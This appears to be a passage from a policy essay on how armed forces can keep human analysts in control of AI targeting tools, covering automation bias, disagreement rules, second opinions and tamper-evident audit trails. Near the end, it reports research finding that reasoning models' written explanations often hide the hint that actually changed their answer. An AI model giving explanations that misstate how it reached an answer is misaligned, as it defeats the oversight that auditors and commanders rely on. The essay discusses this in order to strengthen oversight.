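People may not pay much attention to the confidence number. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately, 20 percent reported a finding when the AI's confidence was 55 to 59 percent, but 48 percent did when it was 60 to 65 percent and a red triangle appeared beside the finding. Among those who had recorded a diagnosis first, the rise was smaller, from 25 to 40 percent. Maven's yellow box could similarly make a small difference in confidence look like a yes or a no.

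### When explanations expose errors

An explanation helps an analyst catch a mistake if it contains a claim the analyst can check against other evidence. One of Everett and colleagues' clinicians noticed that the AI's output described the patient as having a fever, although the case description recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold for fever. When the clinician pointed this out, the AI's reply acknowledged the mistake. The clinician could not have seen this error if the AI had supplied only a diagnosis.

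But people have to do the checking. Buçinca and colleagues' AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and its mistakes came from failing to recognise the one highest in carbohydrates, so participants could have found every mistake by comparing the list with the picture. Yet when the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately chose the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time, far less often than people with no AI. The explanation also gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour, which may have made matters worse by providing a sensible argument for replacing the wrong ingredient. Stating the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

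That experiment is from 2021, and newer language models give fuller explanations, which may be easier to question or just more convincing. *More Isn't Always Better* required participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted before they could answer. This ensures that people read an explanation, but not that they test it. A tool that labels a vehicle a launcher could mark what it identified as tubes, so that the analyst can check whether they are there. If it only states that the vehicle "matches known launcher profiles", the analyst has nothing to check. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to AI advice, but those explanations might have been of either kind.

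### Training, planted cases and loss of skill

Teaching people about automation bias is probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures applied at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about reasoning errors. Training would be more useful if it showed analysts where their tool fails, with examples in snow, under foliage or with decoys, and told them after each answer whether they were right.

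Planted test cases could extend that training into daily work. The armed force would add images whose contents it already knows, some with a wrong label, and tell the analyst the result afterwards. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. Some of the military cases should contain a launcher that the tool has not flagged, to reveal errors of omission. The cases must look real so that analysts don't recognise them as tests, and a reliable procedure must remove them before they reach a target list.

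It takes many planted cases to learn much about one analyst. Someone who accepts one in ten wrong labels still has a 12 percent chance of making no mistakes in 20 planted cases. Pooled results would reveal a problem across a team much sooner.

Unaided practice matters because people need skill to disagree with the tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Most had over 15 years of experience, so they had probably learned the work largely without such tools.

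New analysts who always see the tool's label may never learn to judge cases well without it, and experienced analysts may lose that skill. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) warns that over-reliance on automation can degrade expertise. Requiring analysts to answer before they see the label gives them regular practice, but only if they take it seriously. Someone who knows that the tool's answer is coming may click anything, so the armed force should score first answers as well as final decisions. It could also reserve some cases for analysts to judge without the tool.

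### What fits into the time available

In a hypothetical unit, 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day, with one reviewer per case. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day, which is 14.4 minutes per case at 1,000 cases a day and just under 2.9 minutes at 5,000. If each reviewer loses ten minutes an hour to breaks and other work, the time per case falls to 12 minutes and 2.4 minutes.

| Design | At 1,000 cases a day | At 5,000 cases a day |
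|---|---|---|
| Quick first answer, then the tool's label | Fits easily | Fits if the image is easy to read |
| 30-second delay | Takes 3 percent of the time | Takes 17 percent of the time |
| Written assessment, then the tool's critique (12 minutes in Everett and colleagues' trial) | Barely fits | Does not fit |
| Second person for every case | 7.2 minutes each | 1.4 minutes each |
| One planted case in 50 | Fits | Fits |

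The times from medicine are only a rough guide to how long it takes to assess a target. But even the veterinary radiologists' 190 seconds per X-ray would exceed the time available at the faster pace, and a man's intelligence file would surely take longer to read than a picture of a truck.

Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on the tool. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a 10-second limit on half the images. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the limit and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The average error with the AI's help rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 percentage points. But the error grew more in cases where a wrong AI estimate had apparently overturned a correct judgment about whether the tumour cells exceeded a clinically important threshold. These made up about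 7 percent of all cases with or without the limit, but their average error rose from 19 points without it to 28 with it. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, and some participants might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway. A commander who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss such harm.

At 1,000 cases a day, reviewers could commit to a first answer, see the tool's finding and spend several minutes on its evidence. At 5,000, only a quick first answer and planted cases remain practical for every target, and the first answer is of little use unless the analyst can judge the image at a glance. Reviewers could spend a full 12 minutes on about 850 cases, or 17 percent, if they spent one minute on each of the others. If the tool selected the 850 cases it rated least certain, errors in findings it rated highly certain would get only the one-minute check. A random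 selection would help the armed force estimate its error rate but would leave most individual errors uncorrected. To restore 14.4 minutes for every case, the force would need 100 reviewers instead of 20, or a fifth as many targets.

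## What to do when analyst and tool disagree

In most experiments, participants who disagree with the tool make the final decision themselves, but an armed force can set a rule in advance. It can always follow the analyst or always follow the tool. It can attack only if both identify a launcher, or it can accept an identification from either. It can also ask a third person, collect more evidence or refer the case to a superior. Most of these rules reduce one kind of error but increase another.

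### How each rule changes the errors

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The analyst and the tool are each right 90 percent of the time, about launchers and other vehicles alike, and their errors are independent. Working alone, the analyst finds 90 launchers but also mistakes 90 of the 900 other vehicles for launchers. Because launchers are rare, half of the vehicles the analyst calls launchers are something else.

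The table compares the rules. The third reader is another analyst, also right 90 percent of the time, who independently judges the vehicles on which the first analyst and the tool disagree. In the last column, the tool makes as many false alarms as before, but half of the analyst's false alarms are now also the tool's, perhaps because both mistake trucks carrying pipes for launchers.

| Rule | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | False alarms if half are shared |
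|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst prevails | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Tool prevails | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Both must say launcher | 81 | 19 | 9 | 45 |
| Either is enough | 99 | 1 | 171 | 135 |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 97 | 3 | 25 | 54 |

Requiring the analyst and the tool to agree before reporting a launcher removes nine in ten of the analyst's false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed launchers. Accepting a report from either one results in fewer missed launchers but more false alarms. Requiring agreement loses much of its benefit if the analyst and the tool make the same mistakes, because 45 false alarms then remain instead of nine.

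If either the analyst or the tool always prevails when they disagree, the final decisions are exactly as accurate as that party's, and the other can never correct its mistakes. Guidelines for medical AI nevertheless tend to require that a person be able to overrule the software. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that such guidelines do not specify when overruling is right. They mention a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously hurt after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

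The argument for letting the tool overrule the person is that it may be more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues reply that published claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that a doctor may have information about a patient that the software lacks. In targeting, letting the tool prevail would also allow software to order an attack that the analyst thinks is a mistake. Requiring the analyst and the tool to agree before an attack avoids this, because the tool can then block an attack but not start one. This rule could have saved the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, since the ship's system had reportedly identified the plane as civilian.

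The best rule also depends on how common launchers are. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both person and tool to flag something can be more accurate than relying on the person alone when the thing sought is rare, while accepting a flag from either may do better when it is common. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, requiring both would miss 95 and produce five false alarms. Those 100 errors are as many as the analyst would make alone, so the rule would no longer improve accuracy, though it would still protect vehicles that aren't launchers.

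### What a disagreement does to the odds

Before anyone looks at a vehicle, the chance that it is a launcher is 10 percent. If the analyst says it is, the chance rises to 50 percent. If the tool agrees, the chance rises to 90 percent, because 81 of the 90 vehicles that both call launchers really are. If the tool disagrees, the chance falls back to 10 percent, because the two judgments are independent and equally reliable and so cancel out.

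In the launcher case, the analyst identifies the vehicle as a launcher and the tool classifies it as a water tanker. On these figures, a commander who always followed the analyst in such cases would hit the wrong vehicle nine times out of ten. Attacking would therefore make sense only if sparing a launcher were more than nine times as bad as destroying a vehicle that isn't one. The commander cannot weigh these harms freely, because the law requires them to presume civilian status in cases of doubt.

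The 10 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If someone had just fired rockets from that spot, half of the vehicles there might be launchers, and the chance that this one is a launcher would be 50 percent after a disagreement. Shared errors make both agreement and disagreement less informative. If the tool shared half of the analyst's false alarms, its agreement would raise the chance to only 64 percent, and its disagreement would lower it to 17 percent.

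A less accurate tool should also be given less weight. Analysts reportedly identify objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. If those rates applied to this yes-or-no question, the analyst's identification would raise the chance that the object is a launcher from 10 to 37 percent, and the tool's disagreement would then lower it only to 28 percent. Such a tool should not be able to veto an identification without further checks, because it would reject 40 percent of the launchers the analyst had correctly found.

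A third reader helps less than one might expect. If another equally reliable analyst also says launcher, the chance that it is one returns to 50 percent, so a two-to-one vote is no stronger evidence than the first analyst's word alone. In the example, adding a third reader finds 16 more launchers than requiring the analyst and the tool to agree, but it also adds 16 false alarms, so total errors stay at 28.

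That assumes the third reader is as accurate on disputed vehicles as on the rest. This is optimistic because disputed vehicles are probably harder to identify. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists correctly settled only 69 percent of their disagreements with the tool. A third reader who was right on 70 percent of disputed vehicles would leave six missed launchers and 58 false alarms, more than twice as many errors as requiring both.

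Strong new evidence can change the estimate more than another vote can. To raise the chance that the vehicle is a launcher from 10 to 90 percent, the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely to appear with a launcher as with another vehicle. Two more independent readers who both said launcher would provide that much, but watching the same dusty video again would not. A drone pass from another angle might, if it showed whether the vehicle carried tubes or a tank. But the vehicle may drive away or fire before the new evidence arrives.

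### A further human opinion

The best-developed rule for these disagreements comes from medicine. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose requiring a second opinion from another physician when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. If the system confirms the diagnosis, nothing more is required.

They first consider two doctors who disagree. Each can give reasons, and they can argue until one convinces the other or they realise that they need more evidence. A diagnostic system cannot argue this way. The physician in charge has to take its finding seriously, but can neither confirm it nor properly explain why it is wrong. A second physician makes discussion possible again and keeps responsibility with people.

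Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a diagnosis and then dies before explaining why. They argue that the physician in charge should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis. That seems right, but the physician should not ignore the disagreement either. The colleague's record still gives the physician a reason to doubt the original diagnosis, just as the tool's record gives the analyst a reason for doubt when the tool labels the launcher a tanker.

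Unlike a patient, the driver of a suspected launcher cannot ask for a second opinion, so the armed force has to require one. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second analyst would examine 180 of the 1,000 vehicles in the example. If each second reading took as long as the first, the unit of 20 reviewers described earlier would need about four more people, compared with another 20 to give every vehicle a second reading.

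The rule is close to the tie-breaking arrangement that Berger, Analytis and colleagues found more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. Their result suggests the rule would improve accuracy. But Kempt and Nagel care at least as much about having someone who can justify the decision, and the experiment did not measure that.

An armed force would have to decide what counts as a disagreement. Kempt and Nagel's formal rule applies whenever the system contradicts the physician, but in the introduction to their article they call for a second human opinion only when the system's opinion deviates too far from the physician's. If the analyst identifies a vehicle as a water tanker and the tool classifies it as a delivery van, they disagree about the type of vehicle but agree that it is not a launcher. A sensible rule would require another opinion only when the difference could change what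 the commander is allowed to do.

The rule also depends on the analyst judging first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their article, Kempt and Nagel (2021) concede that physicians may let the system go first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest software that responds only once the physician has given a diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. The software is the better safeguard, since a busy analyst could easily ignore the appeal. Without the software, a fall in disagreements might only mean that analysts had started copying the tool.

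Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the risk of a wrong diagnosis. This exception does not apply well to targeting. An untreated patient may die, but the lack of a second analyst is not in itself a reason to attack. The closest military parallel is a unit under fire, because waiting may endanger it.

### Objections to the rule

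Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If a second physician is needed when an opaque system disagrees with the first, one is also needed when it agrees. A second physician then has to review every case, so the system makes diagnosis slower instead of faster.

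In the colorectal study, doctor and tool reached the same judgment in 8,008 readings, and 17 percent of those judgments were wrong. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, none of these errors would have gone to another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement can make matters worse by reassuring a mistaken clinician. They call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues.

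However, an armed force does not need to review every case. In the example, 10 percent of the vehicles that the analyst and the tool both call launchers are something else, and 10 percent of the vehicles they disagree about are launchers. These two groups are equally uncertain, as Jongsma and Sand's argument would suggest. But of the 730 vehicles that neither calls a launcher, only one is a launcher. The force could therefore get another opinion on the 270 vehicles that at least one flagged, and review only a random sample of the rest. Reviewing the flagged vehicles takes 90 more readings than Kempt and Nagel's rule and covers every vehicle that the force might attack.

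Pozzi and colleagues raise different objections through a hypothetical patient, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Finding a second doctor takes time that the patient may not have. The second doctor may also recommend a third option, and may not judge better than the first.

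Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor ask where the disagreement comes from. The AI may have relied mainly on the scan, while the doctor also knows that the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. The doctor might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes the AI's warning into account without following it. They conclude that no standard procedure can suit every disagreement.

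Identifying a vehicle leaves less room for compromise, because it either is a launcher or is not, and the commander cannot partly attack it. The commander can still keep watching it, much as the doctor can monitor a patient. A force that handles 1,000 vehicles a day also needs a default. It could hold fire while a disagreement is unresolved and still let the reason for the disagreement determine what to do next.

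### Whether a tool can be a peer

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends each work out in their heads each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. On the equal-weight view, neither can assume that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

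Defenders of steadfast views reply that a person may sometimes keep their opinion, even when a peer disagrees. A friend who added up the bill correctly has good evidence that each share is $43, and still has it after the other friend makes a mistake. But the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure. Even so, most philosophers would agree that nobody has to take an absurd answer seriously, such as a share larger than the whole bill.

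The launcher arithmetic fits the equal-weight view, since two equally reliable judgments cancel out when they conflict. Giving them equal weight is different from averaging the two estimates, though. The chance of a launcher is 50 percent based on the analyst's judgment alone and about 1 percent based on the tool's alone. The average is roughly 26 percent, but the correct figure is 10 percent, because the two judgments are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and so leave the starting chance of 10 percent unchanged.

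The steadfast view has more force for the analyst than for the commander, who may have only two labels and two records of accuracy. The analyst can look at the video again, and may be able to point to launch tubes that no water tanker would have. An armed force could require analysts to name such a feature before overriding the tool, and log that reason. This would not stop every mistaken override, but another person could check whether the tubes were there.

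Kempt and Nagel argue that a diagnostic system is not the doctor's peer, because peers give reasons and respond to them. They do not think explainable AI solves this, because a method such as LIME can show which features influenced an output, but the doctor still has to interpret those features as reasons. They reply to the objection that a system certified as accurate should count as equal to a second physician by arguing that accuracy can determine which side prevails without resolving the disagreement.

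A tool's disagreement can be evidence even if the tool cannot explain it, just as people should take a smoke alarm seriously if it has a good record. To estimate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher, a commander needs to know how accurate the tool is on such vehicles and how far its errors overlap with the analyst's. Whether the tool can give reasons doesn't affect that estimate, but reasons do help in finding the mistake. A human colleague can say "I took the pipes for tubes," and the analyst can go back and look.

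Systems developed since 2021 have made this distinction less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues' system acknowledged an error about a patient's fever when a clinician pointed it out, which looks like responding to a reason. But a language model may also accept a wrong objection. To tell whether it responds to reasons, researchers would have to give it good and bad objections and see whether it accepts only the good ones.

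A tool might also be as reliable as the analyst in some conditions but not in others. If it fails in snow, the analyst should give it much less weight there than in clear weather, where it does well and deserves equal weight. Pozzi and colleagues add that people and AI often work from different evidence, so a disagreement may show that each has noticed something the other missed. Having different evidence makes the tool less of a peer, strictly speaking, but possibly more useful.

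### What third opinions have done in practice

Online workers who received a second opinion alongside an AI's advice became more sceptical of the AI but no more accurate. In the first experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw an AI's answers, 15 of which were correct, and some also saw another worker's answer for each review.

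When participants received second opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, they followed its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often but rejected its right answers about six points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the loss in accuracy was at least as large as the gain. At those rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

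Participants relied on the AI less when the other worker disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but they did not rely on it more when the other worker agreed, so they were not simply going with the majority. In a second experiment with 516 people, it made little difference whether Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

Some of the second opinions were also poor. Workers in the lowest-agreement group agreed with the AI on only 30 percent of the reviews, so they can have been right on at most 55 percent. The experiments therefore show the effect of an extra opinion of unknown quality, and a trained second analyst might help more. Participants also saw the AI's answer before giving their own, unlike an analyst who commits to a judgment before consulting the tool.

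In a third experiment, 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. In one group, the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. The 31 people in that group who asked at least once relied on wrong advice 47 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for similar people without that option. They did not reject significantly more correct advice. But this was an exploratory analysis of people who had chosen to ask, and their gain in accuracy, from 69 to 73 percent, was not statistically significant.

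Leaving analysts to decide when to ask also has a weakness. In the two groups that could ask, most participants never did, and those who did asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. A rule that triggers the request whenever analyst and tool disagree does not depend on the analyst having doubts.

If the force does ask someone, it has to choose whom. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) presents a method for finding the expert most likely to disagree with a tool. The study used six physicians' ratings of the quality of 98 cervical examination images. For each physician, the method estimates how the tool's prediction would change if that physician's past ratings counted slightly more in its training. It then picks the physician whose ratings would move the prediction furthest toward the opposite answer.

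In 72 percent of the cases where the physicians were not unanimous, this method found one who disagreed with the tool. Modeling each physician separately did so in 64 percent. The first method also spread requests more evenly among the physicians. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the extra opinions led to better decisions, and 98 cases are too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

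A person chosen because they are likely to disagree with the tool should not break a tie between the tool and the analyst. They would almost certainly vote for the analyst, so their vote would add little information. Choosing someone this way would be more useful when the analyst and the tool agree that a vehicle is a launcher, because it could find the colleague most likely to object before an attack. It would also help with the shared errors that worry Jongsma and Sand. To settle a disagreement, the force should choose someone without regard to how they are likely to vote and hide both earlier answers from them.

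Breast screening programmes have long dealt with disagreements between two human readers. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine each mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third radiologist or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Kempt and Nagel explain that Germany requires a second reading because doctors differ a good deal and mistakes in either direction can do serious harm.

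Arbitration prevents many unnecessary recalls, but arbitrators can also dismiss a cancer that one reader had correctly spotted. Screening programmes can find some of these errors later, when a woman they did not recall turns out to have cancer. An armed force rarely gets such feedback on dismissed vehicles, so it would find it harder to judge its arbitrators.

A recall also leads to more tests before any surgery, so screening can tolerate some false alarms at that stage. An armed force could likewise treat a flag from either the analyst or the tool as a reason to look again, and require both to agree before an attack. In the example, the second look would cover 99 of the 100 launchers, and the 171 false alarms would take up drone time rather than lead to deaths, provided nobody treated a flag as permission to fire.

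### Recording dissent and referring upward

Intelligence services sometimes report a disagreement without settling it. National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, can set out a dissenting agency's view beside the majority's. In October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and cited its attempts to buy aluminium tubes as evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and the Department of Energy, which had the most expertise on the centrifuges that enrich uranium, doubted that the tubes were meant for them. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

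The estimate recorded the dissent, but the majority's view still prevailed. Its readers could at least see that specialists disagreed about what the tubes were for, which a count of agencies would have hidden. A commander likewise needs to know that the analyst saw tubes and the tool labelled the vehicle a tanker. If staff merge these into "10 percent chance of a launcher", the report looks the same as one on a vehicle that nobody has examined. The two findings also suggest what to look for on the next drone pass.

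Referring a case upward gives the decision to someone with more authority, but not necessarily more knowledge. A commander who sees only the two labels cannot identify the vehicle better than the analyst. If all 180 disagreements in the example reached one commander during a 12-hour shift, the commander would have four minutes for each. Analysts who fear blame might also refer cases they could have settled themselves.

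The commander is better placed to decide how much risk to accept and whether to order another drone pass over the vehicle. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish between sources of disagreement, which helps to sort the cases. If the analyst has an informant's report that the tool lacks, someone should check the report before asking for another opinion. If both worked from the same clear video, an independent reviewer may find the mistake. If everyone agrees that the chance of a launcher is 10 percent but disagrees about whether to wait, the commander should decide.

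Deference to rank can undo all of this. An analyst who knows that the commander wants the vehicle destroyed may drop an objection, and a third reader who knows it may favor the assessment that the vehicle is a launcher. The commander should therefore hear about the disagreement before expressing a view.

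## What an audit trail must record, and what it can show

An analyst's objection is of little use if it never reaches the commander, and investigators can weigh it later only if someone recorded it at the time. An audit trail is a time-stamped record from which others can reconstruct what the tool showed, what the person judged and why. Most software already keeps a log, but it often records only who signed in, what they clicked and when. An investigator could use such a log to establish that an officer approved a strike at 09:14, but not whether the officer had watched the video or whether the analyst had reached a judgment before the tool's label appeared.

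### A record for the launcher case

The table shows what a fuller record might contain in the launcher case. The times and figures are invented. The tool classifies the vehicle first, but the screen hides the tool's label until the analyst has answered.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and its age | Drone video from 09:02 to 09:06 today; village map, last checked 14 months ago; informant's report, two days old, which the tool did not have | Old data may explain an error, and different data may explain a disagreement |
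| Model version and settings | Version 4.2; shows a label at 60 percent confidence or more | Engineers can test the same software again |
| Tool's output and confidence | 09:06:30: water tanker, 78 percent | Others can check the tool's accuracy and calibration |
| Initial judgment | 09:09:40: launcher, fairly confident | It gives the analyst's view without the tool |
| What the screen showed | No label until 09:09:40, then "water tanker" in a green box, without the percentage | The analyst could react only to what was visible |
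| Time spent | 2 min 50 s before the label, 1 min 15 s after it | A few seconds would make a real check unlikely |
| Analyst's final decision | 09:10:55: launcher | Comparing it with the initial judgment shows whether the analyst switched |
| Reason for override | Four tubes visible at 09:04:12 | Another person can look for the tubes |
| Approver | The commander, by name, who knew of both findings; 09:14: no attack, second drone pass | It identifies who decided and what they knew |
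| Outcome | Vehicle gone by 09:31, identity unverified | Nobody should count this decision as right or wrong |

Each source needs its own date, because recent video can appear over an old map. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask how developers collected a tool's training data and how often they update it. The same questions apply to the facts the tool looks up, because a model trained last month can still repeat a ten-year-old database entry.

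The record should include how the system displayed its output as well as the output itself. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, a log of only the percentages would have left out the red triangle that may have influenced the radiologists.

The audit trail must have time stamps showing that the analyst recorded an initial judgment before the tool's label appeared. Otherwise, when the final decision matches the label, nobody can tell whether the analyst agreed independently or copied it. The reason for an override should be as specific as "four tubes visible at 09:04:12", because nobody can check a reason like "analyst's judgment".

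Software can fill in most of these fields, so the analyst only has to enter two judgments and a reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles a day, the analyst and the tool disagreed about 180. Spending 30 seconds writing a reason for every disagreement would add 90 minutes of work a day, or four and a half minutes for each of the 20 reviewers.

When the software nominates targets, the armed force should also keep a random sample of what the software examined but did not nominate. Otherwise the audit trail will have no record of the launchers the software missed.

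### Protecting the record from later changes

After a strike goes wrong, the people with the best access to the record may have the strongest motive to change it. Ordinary access controls help, especially if analysts and commanders can add entries but not edit or delete them. They then correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

A hash chain makes secret changes to an audit trail easier to detect. A hash is a short code that software computes from a record, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one. If somebody later changes "launcher" to "tanker" in record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite record 41 and every record after it.

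The people who run the whole system could rewrite the record and recalculate its hashes. To make this detectable, the armed force should send the latest hash every hour or so to somebody outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general. The hash discloses nothing about the target, so the recipient does not need to see any secret material. If anyone later rewrote the entries it covers, the recalculated hash would not match the recipient's copy.

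This protects an entry only after somebody has made it. An analyst can still enter a false reason, and an officer can discuss the real one by telephone. Numbering the records consecutively would expose deletions, but not conversations that never entered the system.

### What many records can show

Suppose a team's log covers 1,000 vehicles in a month, and the analysts and the tool initially disagree about 200 of them. The analysts keep their own view in 120 cases and switch in 80. The override rate is 12 percent of all cases but 60 percent of disagreements. The second figure is more useful for judging the analysts, because a low first figure might only mean that they rarely disagree with the tool.

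Neither figure shows whether the overrides were right. To judge that, the force must know what each vehicle was, and it usually finds out only for vehicles it attacked. Suppose that in 50 of the 120 overrides, the analyst identified the vehicle as a launcher and the commander attacked after further checks. Damage assessments confirm that 40 of the 50 were launchers. In the other 70, the analyst rejected the tool's launcher label, nobody attacked, and nobody found out what the vehicle was.

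The log alone shows only that between 40 and 110 of the 120 overrides were right, or 33 to 92 percent. The lower figure holds if all 70 dismissed vehicles were launchers, and the higher if none were. An officer who reported that overrides were right 80 percent of the time would be treating the dismissed vehicles as if they were like the attacked ones. That would be a mistake, since commanders presumably attack when they are surest.

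Following up a random sample would narrow the range considerably. If drones tracked 20 of the 70 dismissed vehicles and found that the analysts had been right about 15 of them, the best estimate would be that analysts were right in 77 percent of all 120 overrides, with a plausible range of roughly 63 to 87 percent. The force would have to choose the sample before the vehicles drove away. Planted cases avoid this problem, though they may be easier to judge than real ones.

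Damage assessments can also be wrong. A burnt-out truck may be hard to identify, and the unit that attacked it may prefer to believe it was a launcher. The outcome field should therefore record who made the assessment and on what basis, and leave room for later evidence from people on the ground.

Logged review times would replace much of the guesswork about how long people spend on each targeting decision. An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, but that is only the average interval between strikes. Planners probably prepared the list beforehand, so they may have spent far more or far less time on each target.

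The average review time can also mislead. If a team takes 20 seconds to review each of 90 files and 20 minutes to review each of another ten, the average is 2 minutes 18 seconds, far longer than most of the files got. The force should report the median and the share of very short reviews. Even then, a timer measures only how long a file was open, and the analyst may have been away from the desk for part of that time.

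Records from different months can reveal drift, a gradual change in how well the tool or its users perform. Suppose the tool matches the analysts' initial judgments in 85 percent of 1,000 cases in October and 75 percent of 1,000 in December. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall that large, though it easily could if there were only 50 cases in each month. The cause might be snow, a software update or new analysts, and the version and data fields help to distinguish these. A rise in agreement is also worth investigating, because analysts may have found a way to see the tool's label before making their initial judgments.

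### What a record cannot reconstruct

Investigators may want to rerun the software to see whether it gives the same answer, but a language model often will not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times, with its random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly altered the arithmetic. When they rewrote the calculations so that group size made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

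An armed force could therefore require reproducible outputs if it accepted the drawbacks. It would still have to save the original output and the exact data used to produce it, since databases change and vendors retire old models.

A bigger difficulty is that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model could similarly take its answer from an old database label and then write a persuasive explanation that cites the shape of the roof.

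Investigators also need to know what people typed into the system. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a log of these inputs would have shown when the AI might be repeating a clinician's own diagnosis.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that the Pentagon preserve models' written reasoning so that others can audit their outputs. This is worth doing, provided investigators treat the reasoning as a lead to check. If it mentions an informant's report, they can check whether the model had that report and whether removing it changes the answer. A report that the reasoning leaves out may still have influenced the answer. The memo also suggests that the Pentagon buy systems whose written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers, but developers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

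Knowing the outcome makes errors look more obvious than they were. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but said the child was easy to miss unless one was looking for it. War on the Rocks cites this review as an example of how armed forces learn, because investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators could test the analysts more fairly by showing the same video, mixed with uneventful cases, to colleagues who do not know the outcome and giving them the same amount of time.

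People also write differently when they expect somebody to use the record against them. An analyst may tick "imagery reviewed" on every file, or add so many caveats that one is bound to prove right. Keeping records can also distract from the decision. Superiors reprimanded Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a missile alarm in 1983, for leaving his log incomplete. Aviation authorities encourage pilots to report mistakes by limiting punishment for honest ones. An armed force could do the same for analysts who record doubts, though it could not promise immunity for crimes.

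Secrecy limits who can learn from an audit trail. An enemy could use a targeting system's logs to learn what the system can detect and how it fails, so armed forces have good reason not to publish the logs in full. They could still publish totals, such as override rates and median review times, and give complete records to cleared investigators outside the command, so that the public doesn't have to rely on leaks.

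### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed logging duties. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, those systems must automatically record events over their lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor use. Providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The Act is more specific about software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The software's logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This is a useful minimum for civilian systems, but it does not include the verifiers' initial judgment, what their screen showed or their reasons for any decision to override the software.

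None of it applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act excludes whoever operates them. The exclusion for military use would not cover the same software if a police force bought it to search for suspects.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One is "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures to review and validate them. The principle does not specify what a log should contain or how long it should be kept, so each member can decide what records are sufficient.

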